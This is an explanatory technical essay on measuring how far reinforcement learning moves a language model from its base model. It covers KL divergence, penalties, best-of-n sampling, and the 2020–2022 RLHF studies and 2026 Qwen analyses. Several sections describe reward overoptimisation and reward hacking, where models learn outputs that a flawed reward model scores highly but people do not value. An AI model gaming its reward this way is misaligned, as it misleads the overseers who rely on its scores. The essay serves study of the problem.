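# Measuring how far reinforcement learning moves a language model from its base model

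## What it means for training to move a model, and from where

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, using an optimiser to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers also called weights, until it predicts the next token well. The result is the base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses, a scoring rule grades them, and the optimiser makes the better ones more probable. Developers used RL first for chat assistants and then, from late 2024, for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

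RL moves a model in two senses. It changes the model's weights, and it changes the probabilities the model assigns to the same text. Researchers measure both, along with what the training costs and how it affects the model's abilities. The results depend a good deal on which earlier version of the model they use for comparison.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues whatever text it is given. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answers the same words in two sentences and stops. Both outputs contain the right name, so the visible difference is the kind of text each model produces.

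Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format.

Chat RLHF (RL from human feedback) works on whole responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer, and RL then tunes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard order of SFT, then reward model training, then RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, with no sampling and no separate reward model. Many open models that people loosely call RLHF models were trained with DPO instead, which matters for any comparison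 that relies on released weights.

Reasoning RL replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In *Lecture 5* of a course on the subject, Lambert contrasts two requests. Scoring an explanation of opportunity cost requires judging its clarity and completeness, whereas a request for the sum of all primes below 20 earns a reward of 1 if the extracted answer equals 77. For a coding task, the program runs tests. Both settings can use the same RL algorithms, and many current recipes mix the two kinds of reward. Applying reasoning RL directly to a base model, without SFT first, produces an RL-Zero model.

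### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained the best-known RL-Zero model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the training settings. The model writes 16 responses to each question. A program scores them, and the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each score with the others for the same question.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The group's mean reward is 0.25. In the simplest version of the calculation, a response's "advantage" is its reward minus this mean, which is +0.75 for each correct response and −0.25 for each wrong one. The optimiser changes the weights so that the tokens of the correct responses become slightly more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the wrong responses slightly less so. The model then writes new responses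 with its new weights, and the cycle repeats.

If all 16 responses are correct, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. A response the model never writes also earns no reward, so RL has to start from something the model already produces now and then. GRPO keeps each step small by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that pushing the ratio past a set range does not improve the objective. But DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, and clipping puts no comparable limit on the total change.

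An RLHF step for a chat model works the same way, except that it uses the reward model's score instead of the program's result. Developers commonly add a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which discourages the trained model from moving far from it.

### Why the distance is in dispute

The best-known statement of the view that RLHF is a weak form of RL is a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). It compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from the actual results of its games. An RLHF version of AlphaGo would have trained on people's impressions of which board positions looked better. A reward model is a stand-in for such impressions, and after a few hundred or a few thousand steps the language model learns to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly, so developers have to stop training. Karpathy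 judged that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual" RL on a language model in an open domain at scale.

Reasoning models reopened the question within months. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025) describes SFT and RLHF as thin, short stages, and reasoning RL as a stage that allows much longer optimisation because its rewards are hard to game. Lambert has also revised the "elicitation" view he had put forward, that post-training draws out abilities already present in the base model, and now expects it to hold mainly for lighter recipes.

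These claims are about rewards and the length of training. A model's outputs could still change a lot in a short run, or end up near where they began after a long one, so we need a measurement to tell whether chat RLHF barely moves a model and whether reasoning RL moves it much further.

### KL divergence, in both directions

The usual measure of change in a model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models p and q it is

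KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ],

where the sum runs over every possible response y to a prompt. In words: take responses that p writes, ask how many times more probable each one is under p than under q, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The value is zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise.

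KL is not symmetric. Take a prompt with two possible responses, A and B, and a base model that gives each a probability of 0.5. RL raises A to 0.9. Averaging over what the trained model writes,

KL(trained‖base) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats.

Averaging over what the base model writes,

KL(base‖trained) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 nats.

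The gap widens as training goes on:

| Trained model's probability of A | KL(trained‖base) | KL(base‖trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

KL(trained‖base) is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, in this example because the base model already wrote A half the time. If the base model had given A a probability of one in a thousand, a trained model that always wrote A would have a divergence of 6.9 nats. KL in this direction is therefore large when training makes rare responses common, but rises only a little when training removes common ones. KL(base‖trained) grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero. When a trained model settles on one of several answers the base model used to give, the divergence will be small in the left column and large in the right.

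The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters for very small changes, as the top row suggests. Schulman (2020) explains in *Approximating KL Divergence* that when two distributions are close, KL in either direction reduces to the same quadratic formula, as does a family of related divergences.

Papers differ in which direction of the KL divergence they call "forward" and which "reverse". Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call KL(trained‖base) "reverse", which is common usage in work on RL. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) calls the same quantity "forward". The order of the two models is therefore a safer guide than the label. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) avoids the choice by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, is symmetric, and never exceeds log 2. This upper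 limit keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating an average over tokens, but it also makes large differences harder to tell apart.

### Estimating it from samples

The sum over every possible response is too large to compute, so researchers sample responses from the trained model, compute the log-ratio for each and take the mean. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and that a small sample can even give a negative value for a quantity that cannot be negative. In the two-response example, each A contributes log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and each B contributes log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, so a sample with too many Bs has a negative mean.

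Schulman measured the noise using two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart. The true KL is 0.005 nats, and the log-ratio of a single sample has a standard deviation 20 times as large. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL would take about 40,000 samples. Schulman's alternative, known as k3, uses r − 1 − log r, where r is the second model's probability of the sample divided by the probability under the model that generated it. It is never negative and has the same average as the log-ratio. In the two-response example, A now contributes 0.14 and B 2.39, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the mean is again 0.37. In the test with normal distributions, the standard deviation of k3 is 1.42 times the true KL, so about 200 samples give the same standard error as 40,000 with the log-ratio.

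That advantage does not always hold for language models, where Amini and colleagues found that the variance of k3 can grow without bound. Their estimator still uses sampled responses, but it computes the KL exactly over the entire vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token. They prove that its variance is never higher than that of the plain average.

Each of these methods needs text written by the right model. PyTorch's manual page for its implementation of k3, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, states that on tokens the first model did not write, the result is still a nonnegative divergence but does not estimate the KL in either direction. Studies differ in which model's text they use for each direction. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes KL(base‖trained) on the base model's text and KL(trained‖base) on the trained model's text. *Base Models Can Reason*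 computes both directions on the trained model's text, then repeats the analysis on the base model's text.

The measured KL also depends on the prompts. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that one 14-billion-parameter model, after RL, had a KL from its backbone model of 0.084 on mathematics problems and 0.019 on a test of instruction-following. The first value is more than four times the second for the same pair of models, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used.

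### Per token and per response

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the KL of whole responses is the sum of the expected KL at each position. Papers sometimes report this sum and sometimes the average per token.

Per-response and per-token measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. If RL has changed a chat model and a reasoning model equally per token, by 0.01 nats, the change comes to 3 nats over a 300-token chat reply and 60 nats over a 6,000-token chain of reasoning. The reasoning model has then moved twenty times as far per response. A change of 3 nats makes a typical reply about 20 times as probable under the trained model as under the model it started from, while 60 nats makes it around 10²⁶ times as probable. Reasoning responses can be much longer than 6,000 tokens. DeepSeek allowed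 R1-Zero responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and later in the run up to 65,536.

A per-token average also doesn't show where in the response the change occurs. *Base Models Can Reason* finds that RL-trained models differ most from their base models at the start of the response, and that the difference drops sharply afterwards. If a model's whole change were 3 nats in the first 20 tokens, the same change would average 0.01 nats per token over a 300-token response and 0.0005 over a 6,000-token one. Reasoning RL often lengthens responses, so the denominator of this average changes during training.

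The sum shows how far a complete response is from anything the earlier model would have written, and the average shows how much the two models' predictions differ at a typical point in the text. A comparison of chat RLHF with reasoning RL needs both figures, or one of them and the response lengths.

### The starting checkpoint

A KL figure compares two models, and the second is often not the base model. In the InstructGPT recipe, RL starts from a model that has already been through SFT, and researchers usually measure chat RLHF from there. RL-Zero starts from the base model. Published figures for chat RLHF therefore usually measure how far RL moved a model that could already hold a conversation, while those for RL-Zero measure how far it moved a model that could only continue text. RL-Zero has to teach some of what the chat model had already learned from SFT. DeepSeek's rewards for R1-Zero,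 for instance, covered the format of the response as well as the correctness of the answer.

In many RL papers, "base" simply means the model at the start of the run, which makes earlier post-training harder to spot. Shah and colleagues write of fine-tuning a "base language model", but one of the models in their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through post-training.

In a longer pipeline, even the question of how far RL moved the model has no single answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the full DeepSeek-R1 pipeline as SFT on long examples of reasoning, then RL, then more SFT, then a second round of RL that combines checked answers with preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. The two rounds of RL start from different checkpoints, and the second is partly chat RLHF and partly reasoning RL.

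*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures each training stage from the checkpoint just before it rather than from the base model. The paper compares the released checkpoints of several open models, including Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. In Olmo-3-7B, SFT moved the weights by about 15 per cent of their overall size, while RL-Zero moved them by 0.06 to 0.15 per cent. A distance from the base model to a finished assistant would therefore be almost entirely the distance that SFT covered. Measuring from the preceding checkpoint isolates each stage, but the stages then no longer share a starting point.

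Adding the KL of successive stages also doesn't give the total KL from the base model. In the two-response example, if the base model gives A a probability of 0.5, the SFT model 0.9 and the RL model 0.99, then KL(SFT‖base) is 0.37 and KL(RL‖SFT) is 0.07. These sum to 0.44, but KL(RL‖base) is 0.64. A stage of RL can even move a model far from its starting checkpoint while bringing it closer to the base. If RL had instead returned A's probability to 0.5, the RL model's KL from the SFT model would be 0.51 and its KL from the base model would be zero.

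### Inputs, distances and consequences

KL is one of several measures. Some record what went into the training, others how far the model moved, and others how the move changed its abilities.

The RL compute share, the computation used for RL relative to pretraining, measures an input to training and is a poor guide to distance on its own, because much of the RL computation goes into generating responses. For Olmo 3, according to Lambert, generating responses took 5 to 14 times as much computation as the training updates. A group of responses that are all wrong takes as much computation to generate as any other group but doesn't change the weights.

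The distance between a trained model and its base model can be measured in outputs or in weights. For outputs, KL divergence measures the change in the probabilities that the model gives to text. For weights, update sparsity is the share of parameters whose stored values are the same after training as before. It depends partly on the number format, since the common format bfloat16 rounds small changes away. Relative displacement is the size of the weight change divided by the size of the weights before training. Many weights can change without changing the outputs at all, for example if someone reorders the units inside a layer of the network and rewires their connections to match. Shiromani's measure, leverage, connects the two kinds of distance. It is the KL divergence that a weight change produces in the outputs, divided by the KL divergence that a random weight change of the same size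 would produce.

Moving a model can cause forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. It can also produce new behaviour. The usual test for this is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails even over many attempts (pass@k counts the problems solved at least once in k tries). Another sign of new behaviour is reasoning text that no longer reads like ordinary language. A large KL divergence can reflect only a change in tone, while changes at a few tokens can be enough for the model to start answering correctly.

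## Chat RLHF measured by KL divergence: the experiments of 2020 to 2022

In chat RLHF, developers measure KL divergence and also penalize it, to keep the model near the kind of text that the reward model can score sensibly. Three studies from 2020 to 2022 reported how reward changed as KL grew, and later papers still build on their curves. The models in these studies are small and old by present standards. All three studies report KL(trained‖starting) over whole responses, and none starts RL from an untouched base model.

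### The penalty and its optimum

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the penalised reward for a response y to a prompt x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting checkpoint. Averaged over the responses the trained model writes, the log-ratio is KL(trained‖starting). Training therefore maximises average reward minus β times the KL, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward. The penalty had two purposes: to stop the model from settling on a single kind of response, and to keep its responses close to those the reward model had seen.

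This objective has an exact optimum,

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the starting policy, multiply the probability of each response by exp(reward/β), and renormalise. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, derives it by writing out the KL of any policy from π*. That KL equals the policy's KL from the starting checkpoint, minus its average reward divided by β, plus log Z. Since log Z is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest penalised reward is the one whose KL from π* is zero, which is π* itself.

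To illustrate what β does, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, each starting with probability 0.5, and A earns one more point of reward than B.

| β | Factor by which the odds of A rise | Probability of A at the optimum | KL from the start, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.525 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.99995 | 0.69 |

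A large β barely changes the starting policy, and a small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a 2022 paper, treats the starting policy as a prior and the reward as evidence, so that π* is the posterior. On this reading, penalised RL reweights what the model could already write. It can still change the policy a great deal, because a language model gives almost every string some probability and the reward factor can be enormous. At β = 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by about 485 million.

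A real run may also stop well short of the optimum, and its developers partly determine the KL it reaches. According to Lambert, researchers in the first RLHF experiments on language models, in 2019, set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β by up to 2 per cent per update, raising it when the KL was too high and lowering it when the KL was too low. The final KL of such a run mostly reflects the target they picked. Researchers later moved to a small fixed β, and many reasoning RL recipes, including *DAPO* (2025), drop the penalty altogether.

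### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on summaries written by the posters. They then trained the models for a million episodes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that clips its updates, using a reward model trained to predict which summaries labellers preferred.

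People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RL model's summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an SFT model ten times its size. Part of the gain came from the RL models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the RL models by about 5 points, leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65 per cent.

The paper lists the KL between each RL model and its SFT starting checkpoint:

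| Parameters | Reward model | β | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | earlier version | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 1.3 billion | earlier version | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 1.3 billion | earlier version | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| 1.3 billion | final | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| 6.7 billion | final | 0.05 | 14.0 |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the KL by five, but each row is a single run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty on the same Reddit task and on a chat dataset, and found that the final reward did not rise steadily with KL, which it attributes to noise in training. So I would not read anything into a difference as small as the one between 18 and 19 nats.

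At 18 nats, a typical summary is about 66 million times as probable under the RL model as under the SFT model. The task limited summaries to 48 tokens, so the average is at least 0.37 nats per token. This is equivalent to raising the probability of one of two equally likely options from 0.5 to 0.9 at every token. That distance is too large to fit Karpathy's description of RLHF as a thin stage, though the description may fit the amount of training.

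Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with those written by the original posters. Preference for the models' summaries rose at first. With more optimisation it fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for declines. One model reached a KL divergence of 250 nats, or more than 5 nats per token over a 48-token summary, and most of that divergence did not improve the summaries for readers.

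The match between KL and human judgement is looser than it looks, because the two were measured under different sampling settings. In the final evaluations, labellers read summaries generated at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token. The KL between two such models is either zero or infinite, so the reported values must describe ordinary random sampling.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

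Best-of-n sampling gives a feel for the size of a nat. The starting model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. No weights change, yet the procedure has its own distribution over responses, whose KL from the starting model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If we rank the model's possible responses by reward on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a single random response is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. The KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

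The formula gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 5.2 for n = 512 and 10 for n = 60,000. When the KL exceeds about 3 nats, (n − 1)/n is close to 1, so n is roughly exp(KL + 1). The 14 nats of the larger summarisation model therefore correspond to the best of about 3.3 million samples, and the 18 nats of the smaller one to the best of about 180 million.

The derivation treats the ranking as continuous, which fails when individual responses have noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is then only an upper bound. In the two-response example, the best of two samples is A unless both are B, so A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The true KL is 0.13 nats, but the formula gives 0.19. At n = 100, the true value has levelled off at 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6. The formula is close for long replies, where the same text almost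 never comes up twice, but it can be badly wrong for a prompt with a handful of short plausible answers.

### Reward and the square root of KL

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) extended RLHF from summaries to open-ended conversation. The Anthropic team used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They started RL from context-distilled models, which had learned to behave as if a fixed prompt came before the conversation. They considered context distillation much closer to prompting than to SFT on demonstrations, which means the models had more of the assistant's behaviour left to learn during RL than in the Reddit experiment.

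Bai and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to only 0.001, and the KL typically stayed below 100 nats. At 100 nats the penalty reduces the reward by 0.1. On their scale, a difference of that size moves the predicted chance that a person prefers one response from 50 to 52.5 per cent. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. The length of the run and the size of its steps must have been the main limits on the KL.

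When they plotted reward against the square root of KL, the lines were roughly straight for much of training and roughly parallel across model sizes. They explain this with a series expansion. For a small change in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, while reward grows in direct proportion to it because the starting policy has not yet been optimised for that reward. The gain in reward should therefore be proportional to √KL. In the two-response example, suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0. Raising the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.01 to the average reward and produces a KL of 0.0002 nats. Raising it to 0.52 instead doubles the gain to 0.02 and quadruples the KL to 0.0008 nats.

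Bai and colleagues took the straight lines as a sign that most RLHF training stays within this small-change regime. I don't think that follows, because reward can follow the same line at any distance from the starting model. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Then the average reward of the optimum π* is σ²/β above the starting model's, and its KL is σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore exactly σ·√(2·KL), which is linear in √KL whether the KL is 0.1 nats or 100.

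They also speculated about whether RLHF teaches new skills or only narrows the model to some of its existing behaviour, and suggested that RL may only narrow the model along the straight part of the curve. They called the question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined" and did not test the idea. The normal-distribution case gives it some support, since π* is a reweighting of the starting policy and stays on the line throughout. But a straight line in a real run doesn't prove that the run is such a reweighting.

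Bai and colleagues also looked for overoptimisation. Asking people to judge the model throughout training would have required new labels each time, so they split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one as the training reward and the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimisation. Because two reward models can make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than a human comparison would be.

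A later version of the procedure retrained the assistant on fresh feedback roughly every week, and crowdworkers preferred the assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. Earlier in the project, many models had recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A single KL figure would not distinguish those models from the later assistant.

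### The rise and fall of reward

Mapping overoptimisation takes far more labels than people can cheaply supply, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human labellers. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, the "gold" standard, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against a proxy and scored the result with the gold model. The GPT-3 model had already had two epochs of SFT on InstructGPT's demonstrations. They ran PPO without a KL penalty in all but one set of tests.

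The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from their data shows what goes wrong. With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was an answer about potholes that had a fairly high gold score. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and the pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many questions.

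Gao and colleagues wrote d for √KL, following the quadratic argument in Bai and colleagues, and fitted the average gold score with two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

RL: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) differ between the two methods, and b is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Both curves start at zero, rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The RL curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. RL therefore loses its gains more slowly relative to its own peak.

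The evidence for the best-of-n curve is stronger than the evidence for the RL curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. They chose the RL form by trying several on the data they had. The RL form also can't be right near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy models had a smaller coefficient b, so optimization could go further before the gold score fell. In RL, the same value of the coefficient a fitted all the proxy sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

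Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The experiment also measures only the gap between the gold and proxy reward models. It doesn't measure the gap between a reward model and what people want, or any errors that the two models share.

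The rise and fall also appears without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n curve, did about as well. The peak therefore seems better supported than the exact formula. The effect of dataset size is still a gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect.

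### Equal KL is not equal optimisation

The main objection to using KL to measure how hard training has optimised a model comes from the same experiments. Gao and colleagues found that RL moves the model much farther in KL than best-of-n does for the same improvement in gold score, and that it reaches a higher KL before the score starts to fall. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar in 2020. When they compared PPO and best-of-n models with the same average reward, labellers judged the summaries about equal in quality, but the PPO model was farther from the SFT checkpoint.

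The formula for π* helps explain the difference. No policy with the same KL can have a higher average reward than π*, and best-of-n comes close to it. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 samples averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while π* with the same KL of 5.9 nats would average 3.44. RL raises reward by changing weights, and those changes can also alter wording or layout that the reward model ignores, which adds KL without raising reward. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny, well-aimed change can instead transform a model's behaviour while adding little KL.

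With best-of-n, KL grows with the logarithm of n. With RL without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadrupled the KL.

RL and best-of-n look much more alike when compared by proxy score instead of KL. RL starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but peaks at a higher gold score, so a reader might well prefer it on this measure, even though it looks inefficient when measured by KL.

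This limits the usefulness of converting KL to best-of-n. An RL model at 18 nats is as far from its starting checkpoint as the best of 180 million samples would be, but it has not improved as much as it would have from that much selection. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL gives clean trends within one optimisation method and should not be used to compare methods. Even two versions of RLHF can earn different rewards at the same KL. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a variant called ABC earned more reward than standard RLHF at almost every KL. The standard version first overshot and then moved back towards its starting checkpoint, so it had two different rewards at some KL values.

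Chat RLHF and reasoning RL differ in reward, response length and often algorithm. If one produces a larger KL than the other, the model's outputs have moved farther from the base model's, but the model hasn't necessarily learned more.

### Errors in the penalty

A small KL does not guarantee safety from a faulty reward model either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that a KL penalty does not protect against reward errors with heavy tails, where the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the chance that a response's reward is too high by more than t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. A model that learns to write such responses once in a thousand raises its average reward by at least 1,000, while the quality of the other 999 responses is unchanged. The KL is about 0.02 nats, which would look harmless on a training chart.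 Whether real reward models have tails like this is an empirical question.

The penalty can also go wrong in the code. Shah and colleagues studied what happens when developers put an estimate of KL into the training objective. An estimate can have the right average value and still push the weights in the wrong direction. The outcome depends on the estimator, either the plain log-ratio or k3, and on where it goes. In the reward, it is a fixed number that lowers a response's score. In the loss, the optimiser differentiates the estimate itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination, using samples from the current model:

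| Estimator | Position | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | reward | yes | stable |
| Log-ratio | loss | no | unstable |
| k3 | reward | no | collapsed |
| k3 | loss | no | stable |

With the log-ratio in the loss, the average gradient is zero. The model's probabilities always add up to one, so the pushes on the sampled tokens cancel out on average, and the term adds noise but no penalty. GRPO popularised putting the k3 estimator in the loss. Its average gradient at each token is that of KL in the opposite direction, KL(starting‖trained). It penalises the model for dropping what the starting checkpoint would have written, though developers who use it believe it penalises the model for writing what the starting checkpoint would not. Training was still stable, but the combination with the correct gradient produced better models on mathematics and other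 tasks.

Stiennon and colleagues put the log-ratio in the reward, which is the correct combination as long as every sample comes from the current model. But their PPO runs made four passes over each batch, so later updates used samples from a slightly older version of the model, and none of the four combinations is exact for those samples. Two runs with the same β can therefore have different effective penalties, and if a paper reports β without the measured KL, readers can't tell how far the model moved.

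## Reasoning RL measured token by token: Qwen models before and after

*DAPO*, a 2025 recipe for reasoning RL from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has no KL penalty. It explains that RLHF should change a model's behaviour without taking it far from its starting checkpoint, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move a long way, so the restriction "is not necessary".

DAPO's reward also makes the penalty easier to drop, because there is no reward model to exploit. A program gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The developers rewrote the training problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes grading errors rare however odd the reasoning looks.

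A KL penalty on whole responses would also be large for long ones. A 4,000-token response that averages only 0.01 nats per token has a total KL of 40 nats. With the β of 0.05 from the Reddit summarisation runs, the penalty would subtract 2 points from the reward, which is the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer in DAPO.

DAPO reports how much each technique added to the model's score, but not how much removing the KL penalty changed it. Without the penalty, nothing in the training objective refers to the base model, so the outputs could in principle drift from it at every token.

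### Most positions barely change

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team checked this in *Sparse but Critical*, published in March 2026. The team studied two models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that constrains updates more tightly than DAPO does. Both are RL-Zero models, so their RL training started from the base model. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers. Each RL model wrote 32 responses per problem. At every position in these responses, the team gave the RL model and the base model the same preceding text and compared their probabilities for the next token.

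The measure was the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence,

JS(base, RL) = ½ · KL(base‖M) + ½ · KL(RL‖M),

where M is the average of the two models' distributions. Besides its symmetry and its upper limit of log 2, JS has a practical advantage here. The team sampled with a "top-p" of 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together cover 70 per cent of the probability and discards the rest. If the RL model's shortlist contains a token that is missing from the base model's, KL(RL‖base) is infinite. JS stays finite because M covers every token on either list. The team repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions and found the same pattern.

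To give a sense of scale, suppose the next token has only two options, and RL raises the probability of one of them:

| Probability before and after | JS | KL(after‖before), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.64 | 4.5 |

The JS divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of token positions under DAPO and more than 98 per cent under SimpleRL. Although DAPO had no penalty for diverging from the base model, the base model would have assigned almost the same next-token probabilities at most positions in its responses.

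These percentages partly reflect the subject matter. Many tokens in a mathematical solution leave the model little choice, such as the rest of an expression it is copying from the line above. The positions that changed little were mostly ones where the model was already confident. The same training could give a lower percentage on text that leaves more choices open.

The two recipes also differ in ways other than the penalty, and the DAPO model is much stronger, so the gap between 83 and 98 per cent does not measure the penalty's effect. In a cleaner comparison, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, changing only the upper clipping limit. A limit of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20 per cent in an update, for example from 0.01 to above 0.012. DAPO's usual limit is 0.28. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged, but those that did change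 moved further.

Both 32-billion-parameter models differed from the base model most at the start of a response. The average divergence fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, around the final answer. Individual responses followed this pattern less closely, with isolated spikes throughout.

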